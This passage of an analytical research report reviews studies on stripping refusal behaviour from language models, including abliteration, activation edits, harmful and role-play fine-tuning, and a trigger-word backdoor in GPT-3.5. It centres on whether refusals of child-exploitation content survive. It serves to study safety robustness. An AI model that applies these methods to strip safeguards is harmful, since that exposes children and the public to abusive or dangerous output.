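The sexual edit raised refusals of sexual requests from 55% to 95%, as intended, but it also raised refusals about crime from 63.9% to 92.2% and about health from 10% to 70%. In every category, at least one other edit produced a refusal rate as high as the matching edit did, or higher. For example, the legal edit also raised refusals of sexual requests to 95%.

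Because the categories started from different refusal rates, changes in the odds of refusal give a fairer comparison. The sexual edit multiplied the odds by about 16 for sexual content, 7 for crime and 21 for health. The health figure is very uncertain because it rests on only ten requests, of which the model refused one before the edit and seven after. Even so, nothing suggests the effect was concentrated on sexual content.

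In the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, the sexual edit raised refusals of sexual requests from 40% to 55%, and the health edit raised them to 80%.

However, the edits didn't make the models refuse everything. After the sexual edit, Gemma 3 4B refused 3.2% of 500 harmless requests, up from 0.4%. By comparison, it refused 68% of them when Kasliwal and colleagues added a general refusal direction to its activations. The edited model still distinguished objectionable requests from ordinary ones, but it became stricter about nearly all objectionable requests.

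In Llama 3.1 8B, the components selected for different categories largely overlapped. Each selection contained the top 20% of eligible components, and any two selections shared between 70% and 76% of their members, compared with about 20% by chance. The researchers interpret this as a shared network for refusal, but they searched for the components in every category with the same stock phrases for refusing and complying, which they also used to train the edits. The selections may therefore overlap partly because they contain the components that produce such phrases.

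The choice of components also didn't always matter much. The researchers applied the same training to the components that had seemed least relevant. In Gemma 3 4B, this raised refusals on a separate test of sexual requests from 8% to 71%, compared with 74% for the selected components. The choice mattered more in Llama 3.1 8B, where refusals rose from 8% to 46% with the seemingly least relevant components and to 64% with the selected ones. The Gemma results are therefore good evidence that training a model to refuse in one category spreads to others, but weak evidence about which parts of the network are responsible.

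The sexual category is also a poor stand-in for serious harm because the requests used for training are mild. One published example is just a request for three adjectives to describe an intimate encounter. Training on these requests still made the model stricter about crime, which shows how far the effect can spread.

These results seem to conflict with those of Khindkar and Povarova, who reduced one kind of refusal while leaving another almost intact. Part of the reason may be that they compared harmful requests with questions about the model itself, while Kasliwal and colleagues compared different kinds of objectionable requests. Strengthening refusals may also not be the simple reverse of removing them. When Joad and colleagues added any one direction, it caused refusals of every kind, but removing one often left refusals of other kinds in place. If several routes lead to a refusal, activating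 one is enough to cause it, but preventing it may require blocking them all.

Kasliwal and colleagues warn that attacking the shared components could weaken refusals in several categories at once. Their figures support this prediction, but they didn't test it.

### Where sexual content about minors would fit

None of these experiments separates sexual content about minors from sexual content about adults. Petrov uses a single category for sexual content. Joad and colleagues studied 11 categories, none of which is sexual by name, and Khindkar and Povarova left the subject out. Arditi and colleagues pooled their test requests.

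Kasliwal and colleagues say their sexual test group merges four SORRY-Bench topics, one of which is also in their hate group. They identify the topics only by number and don't report separate figures for them. Four topics would make 40 requests, but every percentage published for the group, across all six models, is a multiple of five, which fits 20 requests much better. It's therefore unclear which topics the 55% and 95% describe. If the group had 20 requests, refusals rose from 11 to 19, and those totals could hide even a complete change in refusals on one topic.

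SORRY-Bench includes requests about child exploitation, and Zhao, Joad and Kasliwal and their colleagues all drew on it, so some of their pooled results may include such requests. But with so few requests per topic, a separate figure would be imprecise. None of the experiments has a category for sexual content about real people either. The closest example is the article about the president, which concerns defamation.

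The missing comparison matters because sexual content about minors shares a sexual theme with adult fiction and severe harm to a victim with violent crime. If a model's refusals are organised mainly by theme, an edit aimed at adult fiction should considerably weaken refusals about minors. If they are organised mainly by the seriousness of the harm, the same edit might leave those refusals largely intact, while one based on requests about crime would weaken them.

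Joad and colleagues found that refusals based on harm and refusals based on content policy lie closer to each other than to refusals of unclear or impossible requests. That suggests refusals of adult fiction and of content about minors belong to the same broad group, but it doesn't show how close together they are. A researcher could measure the angle between the refusal directions for these two categories from activations alone, before the model writes any reply. If the angle were small, it would be hard to remove one kind of refusal without the other. A large angle wouldn't settle whether they can be removed separately, since directions 75 degrees apart in Gemma still had components in common late in the network.

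## Before-and-after tests of abliterated models

Testing a model before and after abliteration shows directly whether its refusals about minors disappear along with its other refusals. In one test, six models together fulfilled 10 of 60 requests about child exploitation before the edit and 54 of 60 after it. Abliteration doesn't always remove refusals so completely. In another test, a much larger model still refused about half the requests for sexual content after the edit, and ten abliterated versions of one Google model varied widely in how much they still refused.

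### A test that includes child exploitation

In *One Pass to Break Them All*, Orr (2026) tested five safety-trained chat models from Google, Mistral, Nvidia, Meta and Alibaba, ranging from 8 to 30 billion parameters. The control was a community fine-tune of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, trained to drop safety restrictions. The test set had 110 direct requests, ten on child exploitation and 20 on each of five other subjects. Orr gave every request to all six models, abliterated them with an automated program, and repeated the test.

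| Category | Replies | Fulfilled before | Fulfilled after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 120 | 14 | 120 |
| Chemical weapons | 120 | 17 | 120 |
| Malware | 120 | 32 | 120 |
| Biological weapons | 120 | 15 | 119 |
| Violent extremism | 120 | 7 | 113 |
| Child exploitation | 60 | 10 | 54 |

Counted separately, the five safety-trained models fulfilled 32 of 550 requests before the edit and 539 after it. The edit targeted refusals in general and removed most refusals about children too, as one would expect if one direction can produce refusals in many categories.

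The table includes the uncensored control, which accounts for 63 of the 95 requests fulfilled before the edit, so the "before" column makes the safety-trained models look more permissive than they were. The other five models refused at least 40 of their 50 requests about child exploitation, and all 50 if the control fulfilled all ten of its own.

Orr doesn't break down each model's results by category, but some can be worked out from the totals. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano refused all 110 requests before the edit and fulfilled all 110 after it, including all ten about child exploitation. Each of the other models left at most four requests unfulfilled across all categories after the edit, so each must have fulfilled at least six of those ten.

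### The six requests that models did not fulfil

After the edit, the models failed to fulfil 14 requests. Six of these concerned child exploitation, which made up only 9% of the replies. The models kept 12% of their refusals in that category (6 of 50), compared with 6% for violent extremism (7 of 113) and 0.2% for the other four subjects combined (1 of 402). On these figures, refusals about child exploitation were slightly harder to remove than the rest.

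Orr doesn't accept this reading and says the remaining failures in both categories "were not residual safety", because the models had misinterpreted the requests or written sanitised versions. Misinterpretation is a good reason to discount a failure, but sanitising is less convincing, since leaving out the sexual content is a way of declining to write it and Orr's own scoring rules count sanitised replies as refusals. Orr doesn't give separate counts for the two explanations, so anywhere from none to nearly all of the six could be residual refusals.

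The scoring rules could also have undercounted harmful replies. Orr counted partial answers as refusals, and counted a reply about child exploitation as compliance only if it contained sexual content involving minors. But that category also included requests for advice on grooming, which a reply could give without any sexual content. If the judge applied the rule strictly, the figure of 54 may be too low.

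Ten requests are also a small sample. A simple 95% interval for 54 out of 60 runs from about 80% to 95%, but it treats the 60 replies as independent, when they are ten requests repeated over six models. If one request was easy to misread, several models may have failed on it for the same reason. Since Nemotron fulfilled everything, one request can account for at most five of the six failures, but two could account for all of them. At the extreme, if all models responded alike, the sample would effectively be ten, and nine successes out of ten give an interval of roughly 60% to 98%. Even 60% is far above the 17% that the models fulfilled before the edit. The difference between 90% for child exploitation and 100% for phishing is much less certain.

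Claude Haiku 4.5 classified the replies and a manual audit followed, but Orr doesn't report how many classifications the audit changed. The classifications may have been lenient. All 120 malware replies passed after the edit, even though Orr required functional code and limited replies to 512 tokens (roughly 400 words), and some of the requested programs would be hard to complete in that space. Orr also ran the models without a system prompt. In experiments by Arditi and colleagues, the system prompt made a large difference to one Llama-2 model.

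Orr works for Alice, a company that sells AI safety services and calls maintaining the guardrails of commercial models an important part of its work. Alarming results about open models are good for its business, which is a reason to want an independent replication, though the paper's counts are at least consistent with one another.

Orr didn't test sexual content about adults, which is the study's largest gap for this report. Refusals about minors mostly disappeared, but the results don't show whether they were more or less durable than refusals of adult fiction in the same models. The study also has no category for sexual content about real people. Child-safety tests are hard to expand, partly because of legal limits. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes child-safety tests restricted to text-based harms that its developers could lawfully examine.

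### An uncensored model that still refused

The control was a fine-tune that its maker had trained to be uncensored, but it still refused 47 of the 110 requests before Orr abliterated it. Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 98. After abliteration, the control fulfilled 107.

In the control, abliteration removed nearly all the refusals that had survived such training, which gives little support to the idea that they were more deeply rooted than the ones the training removed. A simpler explanation is that the training data didn't cover their subjects well. Ordinary uncensoring data might teach a model to write insults and erotica while containing few requests about nerve agents.

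It isn't clear how the control treated requests about children before the edit. Orr's totals are consistent with it refusing all ten or none.

### A large model that kept half its sexual refusals

Shi, Chen and Shen (2026), in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, applied the single-direction edit to GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model has 320 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as any model in Orr's test. Refusal rates on seven sets of harmful requests fell by 41 to 89 percentage points. The researchers found no drop in ability on four tests of knowledge and mathematics.

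They broke down the remaining refusals by subject for 150 requests from the benchmark StrongREJECT. Before the edit, the model refused at least 96% of the requests in every category. Afterwards it refused:

| Category | Requests | Still refused |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 26 | 62% |
| Sexual content | 22 | 50% |
| Hate and harassment | 25 | 48% |
| Disinformation | 21 | 38% |
| Non-violent crimes | 29 | 21% |
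| Illegal goods and services | 27 | 15% |

The figure for sexual content is 11 of 22 requests, with a 95% interval of 31% to 69%. The interval for illegal goods is 6% to 32%, so the two overlap only slightly and the difference between the categories is probably real. The label "sexual content" could cover requests about adults, minors or both.

The pattern may have arisen because the researchers computed the refusal direction mostly from requests for illegal procedures, and such a direction might fit sexual or violent requests less well. Shi and colleagues tested this by computing new directions only from requests about violence, sexual content and hate, and removing between one and 12 of them at a time. Refusals of other requests in those three categories fell from 99% to between 20% and 47%. Because some refusals remained, a poor match between the direction and the subject is unlikely to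 be the full explanation.

A smaller finding from *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) is consistent with this. The paper compared how well a selected set of internal features accounted for refusal in seven categories. In both models it examined, the fit was worst for adult content and child abuse. Refusals on sexual subjects may depend partly on components that a general search for refusal tends to miss.

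The procedure could also explain the difference from Orr's results. Orr's program searched automatically for an effective edit to each model, while Shi and colleagues mostly used one fixed method. Their company has published the edited model, so they had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate how many refusals remained.

### Results vary between models and edits

Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, found that abliteration works better on some models than on others, although Orr's five safety-trained models all ended at 96% to 100% compliance. Young edited five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release, using the same program as Orr. A separate model then judged the replies to 972 harmful requests that had not been used to choose the edits.

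With edits based on refusal directions, the newer release in each pair refused between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more than the older one. With another method, which adjusts the weights without computing a direction, the range was from 26 points less to 34 points more. One edit made Gemma 4 31B refuse more than it had before. Young allowed only edits that barely changed how the model began its replies to harmless requests, so a hobbyist who cares less about side effects might remove more refusals. Repeated runs of the search also gave different results, and only one of the per-pair differences was clearly larger than this variation. Still, the results vary too much to assume that Orr's 98% applies to an untested model.

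Different edits to the same model can also have very different effects. In *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, Abliterlitics, a community project that audits altered models, compared Google's original with ten abliterated versions on 400 harmful requests. The original fulfilled 21% of them, and the abliterated versions fulfilled between 45.8% and 89.8%. The table shows the original's compliance rate in each category and the range across the ten abliterated versions.

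| Category | Requests | Original | Abliterated versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 67 | 10% | 76–100% |
| Misinformation | 65 | 28% | 74–97% |
| Harmful content | 22 | 0% | 36–95% |
| Harassment | 25 | 0% | 24–96% |
| Illegal activity | 65 | 5% | 18–98% |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 0% | 18–100% |
| Copyright | 100 | 56% | 24–77% |

The audit has no separate category for sexual content. Its harassment category is perhaps the closest to sexual content about real people, since both can target a particular person. Harassment is also one of the categories where the versions differ most.

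One version had the lowest compliance rate in every category except copyright. It fulfilled 76.1% of the requests about cybercrime but only 17.9% of the chemical and biological ones. A single mechanism, weakened equally in both categories, could explain this gap without selective loss, because the original model refused chemical and biological requests more often to begin with. For cybercrime, the odds of refusal fell from 60:7 to 16:51, a factor of about 27. The same factor would produce the chemical and biological result if the original model refused 99.2% of such requests. It refused all 56 in the audit, which is consistent with that rate.

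Comparing two versions avoids this problem because both started from the same model. The first fulfilled 34 of the 56 chemical and biological requests and 63 of the 65 misinformation requests. The second fulfilled 52 and 55. If the two edits differed only in strength, the stronger one should have produced at least as much compliance in both categories. Instead, each version complied more in one category, which suggests that different edits weaken different refusals. The evidence is modest, however. The second version also left 86 replies without a final answer, against 47 for the first, which could account for its lower misinformation score.

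### An adapter that loosened one subject

Abliterlitics also tested two adapters, small sets of extra weights that their maker trained and attached to the otherwise unchanged model. This is a form of fine-tuning. One adapter had a much narrower effect than any of the ten abliterated versions. It raised compliance with cybercrime requests from 7 to 24 of 67. Compliance stayed at 0 of 25 for harassment and 0 of 22 for harmful content, and rose from 0 to 2 of 56 for chemical and biological requests.

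Compliance also rose somewhat outside cybercrime, from 18 to 25 of 65 requests on misinformation and from 3 to 6 of 65 on illegal activity, although Abliterlitics describes every other category as unchanged. The odds of compliance rose by a factor of about 4.8 for cybercrime, compared with 1.6 for misinformation and 2.1 for illegal activity. With so few requests these factors are rough, but they suggest that the adapter affected cybercrime most. The other adapter was the same size and raised overall compliance to 79.5%, so small adapters don't always have narrow effects, and the difference probably came from the training material.

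The adapter is some evidence that a maker can weaken refusals on one subject while leaving most others in place. It doesn't show that someone could do the same for adult fiction without affecting refusals about minors, because both kinds of request share a sexual theme. A test would need an adapter trained on adult fiction and separate refusal counts for each kind of request.

### Why refusals are hard to score

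All of these figures depend on how a person, or more often a model, classifies refusals. The simplest method, searching replies for stock phrases, can badly overcount or undercount them. In the Gemma audit, it underestimated compliance by 13 percentage points for the most compliant version and overestimated it by 8 points for another, compared with a language model that classified each reply. Young found no consistent bias across edited models, but the two methods differed by an average of 7 points per model.

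Phrase searches miss refusals that are worded without a stock phrase. Shi and colleagues describe a reply to a request about self-harm that refuses by expressing worry and urging the user to seek help. On StrongREJECT, a search for standard openings counted refusals to 27% of requests by their edited model, while a model judge counted 38%. Sexual requests about children can prompt similar replies. In the test by Li and colleagues, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended a helpline.

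The problem is worse for abliterated models because the program that Orr and Young used chooses its edits partly by counting stock phrases. It may choose an edit that removes the phrases but leaves some refusals. Young cites an unreviewed report in which a phrase search found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 requests and a model judge found more than 33.

Disclaimers cause the opposite error. Orr found that abliterated models often warned that something was dangerous and then supplied it. A scorer that checks only the opening would count this as a refusal. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) uses a written rule that counts a reply as compliance if the requested material follows the warning. Orr takes the warnings as a sign that the models still detect harm, but they could also be learned phrases that the edit didn't remove.

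Sanitised replies are the hardest to classify. The same written rules count a reply as a refusal if it stays on the subject but leaves out the harmful specifics. A judge can check whether a reply about weapons or malware contains the instructions, but there is no such test for fiction. A model might end a sexual scene early or make a young character an adult without saying that it has declined. A judge that checks only whether the model answered will count both replies as compliance.

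Experience with model judges supports this concern. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) had three models score translations and summaries of court material. Their agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was about 0.98 for refusals and 0.75 to 0.80 for disclaimers. The models couldn't score sanitisation consistently, so the researchers dropped it. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a model judge often failed to recognise implicit refusals about bias and toxicity. For those subjects, the researchers asked the judge whether the reply contained biased or toxic material instead of whether the model had refused. Orr's rule for child exploitation works similarly, so it is more reliable than a general question about refusal, despite the trouble with grooming advice.

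Even good judges are mostly untested on edited models. Young cites an earlier comparison that measured judges' agreement with human labels beyond chance. Phrase matching scored 0.37, the judge Young used scored 0.61, and the best model judges scored about 0.81. But nobody had checked Young's judge against human labels on edited models' replies, which may be repetitive or incoherent in ways that ordinary replies are not.

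Unfinished replies can also distort refusal rates. When Shi and colleagues gave the original GLM model 100 harmless requests, it refused 5, but another 21 replies were cut off by the length limit. Counting every reply that didn't comply as a refusal would have given a rate of 26%. After an edit, unfinished replies can instead exaggerate the drop in refusals. As the researchers removed more directions, the share of unfinished replies rose from 3% to as much as 21%, which accounted for part of the apparent drop.

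The Gemma audit handled unfinished replies differently, because its judge read the model's hidden reasoning as well as the final answer. The most compliant version gave no final answer in 80 replies, but the judge recorded only 41 refusals in total, so at least 39 of those replies must have counted as compliance because of their reasoning. This makes sense if the concern is whether harmful information appears anywhere in the output, but a user who sees only final answers would have received less than the 89.8% compliance rate suggests. The audit probably also counted some failures as refusals on copyright, where six of the ten abliterated versions complied less often than the original. Abliteration is unlikely to make a model more protective of song lyrics, so these versions more likely failed to recall the text or finish the reply.

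A judge model can also refuse to score replies. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a Brazilian language model, describes a Claude judge that declined to score two of six safety items regardless of what the tested model wrote, so the average silently covered only the other four. In a test about child exploitation, such refusals could exclude the replies that matter most. Orr also used a Claude model as judge, but reports a classification for all 1,320 replies, so the child exploitation figures don't seem to be missing any.

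## What role-play and uncensored fine-tunes still refuse

Role-play fine-tunes often still refuse direct requests for harmful material, even when their makers wanted a model without refusals. Four such community models refused between 66 and 99 of 100 harmful requests before hobbyists abliterated them. These counts are poor evidence about sexual content involving minors because they combine all subjects. They also seem to come from direct requests, whereas people mostly use these models inside a story, and fine-tuning can change behaviour much more in one setting than in the other.

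### Why fine-tuning removes refusals unevenly

Fine-tuning works through examples, so its effects depend on what the examples contain. Each one typically consists of a system prompt, a user's message and the reply that the model should learn to give. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity:

loss = −Σ log *p*(reply | system prompt, message)

Here *p* is the probability the model assigns to the reply in that context, and the sum is over all examples. The loss falls as the sample replies become more likely in their contexts. Behaviour in other contexts changes only because the same weights produce it, and it can change a lot or hardly at all.

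Training a chat model on scenes between adult characters teaches it to stay in the story. The model may still refuse a blunt request with no characters or scene, because such a request looks more like the examples the original developer used to teach refusal. If the same request comes up in the middle of a scene, it looks more like the new training data, and the model may continue. A test made up of blunt requests would then overstate how often the model refuses in actual use.

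In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed that fine-tuning can make refusals depend heavily on context. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse ordinary harmful requests but answer those containing three extra words. The resulting model gave seriously harmful replies to 4.2% of plain test requests and to 63.3% of the same requests with the words added. The researchers created this difference to show that a safety audit could miss it. Training on role-play data would probably produce a less sharp difference, but an audit that used only direct requests could miss that too.

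### How little training it takes

The same paper is the standard early evidence that a small dataset can undo refusal training. Qi and colleagues collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited. GPT-4 rated each reply for harm from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of replies rated 5 before and after fine-tuning. The starting figures differ because the researchers used a different system prompt with each dataset.

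| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8 → 88.8 | 0.3 → 50.0 |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8 → 91.8 | 0.3 → 80.0 |
| 10 examples of an obedient identity | 0 → 87.3 | 0 → 68.2 |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |

The ten identity examples are the closest to role-play. They contained nothing toxic, but taught the model to present itself as a new character that always obeys and to carry out harmless instructions in that role. The researchers tested the model with the same system prompt they had used in training, so the 87.3% measures what it did in character. It may have kept more of its refusals outside that role. Before training, the same system prompt had not made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with any of the requests.

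Training on Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary collections of instructions and answers, weakened refusals, although neither was designed to do so. In 2026, researchers reported that training on a single request could weaken refusals across many categories.

In both models, training on any of the harmless datasets weakened refusals about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning more than other refusals. None of these subjects is sexual or concerns children. Qi and colleagues suggest that the developers' safety training, or the text used in pretraining, may have covered some subjects better than others.

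Differences in how often the model refused each subject before the Alpaca training could also explain some of the pattern. At that point, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the worst kind of reply to about 18 of the 330 requests (5.5%). If most of these concerned subjects such as political campaigning, the model was already closer to complying on those subjects, and an equal cut in the odds of refusal would have removed more refusals there.

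Fine-tuning on deliberately harmful data left much less room for refusals to survive in some categories but not others. After 100 harmful examples, only about 27 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 330 replies fell short of the top harm rating. Each category contained 30 requests, so the model can't have refused all the requests in any one category. In Llama-2, 66 replies fell short, so it could have refused every request in two categories.

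### Training a model to play a character

The most direct test of how role-play training affects refusals is *Beware of Your Po!* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 95 versions of Llama 3 8B, each to speak as a different character. The original model refused about 512 of 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark, while the trained versions refused about 389 on average, or 75%.

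Refusal rates varied widely between characters. The version trained as Freddy Krueger, the murderer in a series of horror films, refused 23.5% of harmful requests, and the version trained as Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. The versions trained as Stephen Hawking and Queen Catherine refused 88.9% and 94%. The researchers conclude that the more villainous the character, the more refusals the model loses.

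A villain's training data may teach the model to be someone who would help with a crime, or it may just contain harsher language. The researchers found that the riskier examples for Gaston were more abrasive than the rest, which supports the second explanation. But their method for spotting risky examples flagged almost the same share of the data for Gaston (41%) as for Krueger (40%), even though Krueger's version refused only about half as often as Gaston's. The method also used the character's profile when scoring each example, so it can't cleanly separate the character's effect from the wording's.

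The researchers then trained three models on ten of the characters. The table shows the average refusal rate over three sets of harmful requests and a role-play score based on how much each model's replies overlapped with reference answers.

| Model | Refused before | Refused after | Role-play score before | Role-play score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 21.5 | 26.6 |
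| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 18.8 | 26.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 19.9 | 28.6 |

Llama lost the most refusals although its role-play score improved the least. The loss therefore depends a good deal on the starting model and is not simply a result of learning to play a character. The role-play score is a crude measure, however, because it is based on overlap with a reference answer, and a model can match a character's phrasing without staying in character for long.

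The training data also differ from what hobbyists use for erotic fiction. In this experiment the characters answered instructions, so the training examples resembled the test requests in form. Long scenes between adults resemble those requests less, so training on them might remove fewer of a model's refusals to direct requests. The study gives no separate refusal rate for sexual content.

### A role-play model that refused 87 of 100 requests

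In January 2026 a hobbyist abliterated a 12-billion-parameter role-play fine-tune. The model refused 87 times in 100 before the edit and 9 times in 100 after it, according to *DavidAU/Rocinante-X-12B-v1-Heretic-Uncensored* (2026), a summary on the hosting service Featherless.

The 87% refusal rate is surprising because the fine-tune's maker wasn't trying to preserve refusals. Drummer, a software engineer who makes models for creative writing, says they are for uses that "require no alignment". The model's card, the page that introduces it to users, lists refusing in "soft or hard ways" among the faults to look for. One tester praises its smooth transitions between ordinary and sexual scenes. A model that refused 87% of requests in fiction would be unlikely to earn that praise, so it probably behaves very differently in fiction than in the refusal test.

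Judging the effect of the role-play training requires the refusal rate of the model it started from. Drummer's card gives no refusal figures, but two of the fine-tune's testers compare it with Nemo or call it Nemo, which suggests that it started from Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model by Mistral and Nvidia. DavidAU's *Mistral-Nemo-Inst-2407-12B-Thinking* (2026) and MuXodious's *Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407-absolute-heresy* both report 87 refusals in 100 for the chat version of Nemo before abliteration.

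If the fine-tune and its parent both refused 87 requests, role-play training didn't change the overall number of direct requests refused. That would fit the idea that training on fiction mostly changes behaviour in fiction. The abliteration that followed removed about nine-tenths of the refusals.

But this conclusion rests on several guesses. DavidAU produced both the altered fine-tune and one of the altered parents, and may have copied the number from one model's description to the other's. Drummer may also have started from the base version of Nemo, in which case the refusals must have come from the fine-tuning data. Even if both scores of 87 are genuine, refusals could have decreased on some subjects and increased on others.

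Other community models also refused most requests before abliteration. *Cydonia 24B v4.3 absolute heresy* reports 74 refusals in 100 for a 24-billion-parameter model, and MuXodious's *Snowpiercer 15B v4 absolute heresy* reports 66 for a 15-billion-parameter model. Hugging Face's *NemoMix Unleashed 12B heretic* reports the highest count, 99, for a merge of several Nemo-based models. If the counts are comparable, the merge refused more than the chat model in its family, so community training and merging don't always reduce refusals.

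The counts may not be fully comparable, since the uploaders used different versions of the abliteration program. They are also self-reported, and such programs tend to count refusals by matching stock phrases, which introduces errors.

None of these descriptions reports a refusal rate for sexual content, including content about minors or real people, or a test inside role-play. To measure how much the setting matters, a researcher would have to give the parent model and the fine-tune the same requests, once directly and once within a story. If a model refused 87% of the direct requests but 20% of those in the story, its remaining refusals would hardly affect role-play, its main use.

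The uncensored control in Orr's test raises the same problem, because its 47 refusals out of 110 were also of direct requests.

### Refusal and persona

A refusal may be harder to trigger in fiction because it depends on the persona, or character, that the model has adopted. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) found evidence of this in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Zhong and Li computed a "compliant persona" direction from instructions to be compliant and instructions to be the opposite, using a method similar to the one Arditi and colleagues used for the refusal direction. They then added this direction while the model responded to 313 harmful requests.

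| Model and condition | Refused | Bypassed refusal | Broken output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, normal | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Llama, persona added | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| Qwen, normal | 69.0% | 5.1% | 25.9% |
| Qwen, persona added | 31.9% | 30.0% | 38.0% |

Refusals nearly vanished in Llama, but more than half of its replies became incoherent or otherwise unusable. The 42.2% compliance figure may also be too high. It closely follows the verdicts of Llama Guard, which marked 41.9% of the replies as unsafe, while a judge trained to score how much harmful help a reply contains put the success rate at 7%. Zhong and Li argue that the second judge misses partial leaks of harmful information. But Llama Guard can badly overcount unsafe replies. In another of their conditions, it marked 98.1% of replies as unsafe when the measured leakage was close to zero.

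The researchers then asked whether the persona stops the model from working out that it should refuse, or only from expressing the refusal. With the persona active, Llama refused 2.6% of requests when they added a refusal direction early in its processing, 42.8% when they added it late, and 65.5% when they added it at two late points. They conclude that the model still computes a refusal but that the persona blocks it near the end. Khindkar and Povarova also found that refusals of different kinds had more in common late in the network, so a block there would affect many kinds at once.

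Part of the supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. Removing the persona direction at layer 20 brought Llama's refusals back to 96.8%, but the researchers had added it at that same layer, so this mostly undid their own change. Removing it at layer 18 had almost no effect, as expected, since the persona hadn't yet been added. The result at layer 22 is more useful, because removing the persona direction there restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction left them at 1.6%.

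Zhong and Li derived the persona in these experiments from instructions to comply, so it isn't a character in the usual sense, and we would expect a tendency to comply to reduce refusals. The angle between the persona and refusal directions was about 100 degrees in Llama and 106 in Qwen, so they aren't exact opposites, which would be 180 degrees apart. A small opposing component can still matter when the added persona is strong. They also extracted directions for traits such as evil and nurturing, but measured only how these changed the tone and coherence of replies. The low refusal rate of the Freddy Krueger model therefore remains unexplained.

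If role-play training shifts a model's persona in a similar way, it could leave the refusal mechanism intact but stop it from taking effect in a story. The model would still refuse when addressed as an ordinary assistant. This would explain how a fine-tune could refuse 87 of 100 direct requests and still satisfy users who want uninhibited fiction. But Zhong and Li changed activations temporarily in two fairly small models, without fine-tuning, and didn't report results by subject. It is unknown whether refusals about minors depend on persona as much as refusals of adult fiction do.

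Hermes 4, a family of models from Nous Research, provides some looser evidence that fine-tuned models are sensitive to their assigned role. Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Hermes 4 Technical Report* as more willing than its competitors to treat a fictional request as role-play and answer in character. When they changed the label on the model's turns from "assistant" to a first-person word and supplied a suitable system prompt, it often spoke as a peer, with fewer disclaimers about being an AI. These are qualitative observations about style, and the report doesn't say whether refusals also fell.

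### Limits that fine-tuners keep on purpose

Some fine-tuners who want fewer refusals still want models to refuse certain requests. Nous Research measures refusals with its own RefusalBench, a set of 166 requests that leading models usually decline, in 32 categories. A model gains credit for answering in 29 of the categories and for refusing in the other three. Those three are exploitation and human trafficking, suicide and self-harm, and what Teknium and colleagues call "minor specific harm", which presumably means harm to minors.

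The benchmark is good evidence of what the company wants, but the report gives only overall scores, which can't show whether the models behave that way. The largest Hermes 4 model scored 57.1 in reasoning mode, or about 95 of 166 requests. If the categories are of similar size, about 16 requests fall in the three where refusing is correct. The model would get the same score whether it refused all 16 and answered 79 of the other 150, or refused none of the 16 and answered 95 of the others.

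Some of the lowest scores suggest that the three categories are hard to grade. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 4.79, which means it got about eight requests right. A model that refused everything should get about 16 right, so either the three categories are smaller than average or the judge didn't count some of the replies in them as refusals.

The scores also depend on whether the model reasons before answering. The 14-billion-parameter Hermes scored 74.3 with reasoning and 39.9 without it, using the same weights. Any claim about which refusals a fine-tune has kept needs to specify the reasoning mode as well as the requests.

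A fine-tuner can also act on such a preference by adding refusals to the training data. Qi and colleagues tried this with general safety examples. After training on 100 harmful examples alone, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of reply to 91.8% of requests. Mixing in ten safety examples lowered the rate to 72.1%, and mixing in 100 lowered it to 23%. Even the best mixture didn't restore the original rate of 1.8%.

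Safety examples helped less with ordinary data. With Alpaca, 250 of them reduced the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and 1,000 did no better.

For role-play, Zhao, Hu and colleagues developed a method that identifies the training examples most likely to weaken safety and penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour on them. Llama 3 8B trained this way refused 87.1% of harmful requests on average, compared with 73% after ordinary role-play training and 95.1% before any role-play training. Its role-play score was about the same as with ordinary training. Refusals are thus largely separable from role-play ability, at least as this score measures it, and fine-tuners can often avoid losing them.

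Both methods protect refusals in general. Training a model to write adult fiction but still refuse sexual content about minors would require examples that teach the difference, and neither study tested that.

Hobbyists sometimes limit how much of a model's refusal behaviour they remove, without exempting a specific subject. In *Nemo Instruct 2407 MPOA v4 12B*, grimjim reports choosing not to maximise compliance when abliterating Mistral Nemo, for the sake of varied writing, and says the model sits near a threshold for some safety refusals. The description doesn't single out any subject for protection.

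Makers also want role-play models to keep one kind of refusal, where a character in a story turns down a proposal. A model that has lost the ability to write this produces dull characters who agree to everything. *Mistral Nemo Instruct 2407 SEMI*, a model on Hugging Face, merges the original chat model with a version stripped of refusals. Its maker found that the merged model balanced in-character refusals better while still not flatly refusing instructions. A model that writes a character's refusal is still doing what the user asked, so anyone counting refusals in role-play would have to separate these from the model's own refusals. A search for stock phrases could easily confuse the two.

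### Refusals that return by accident

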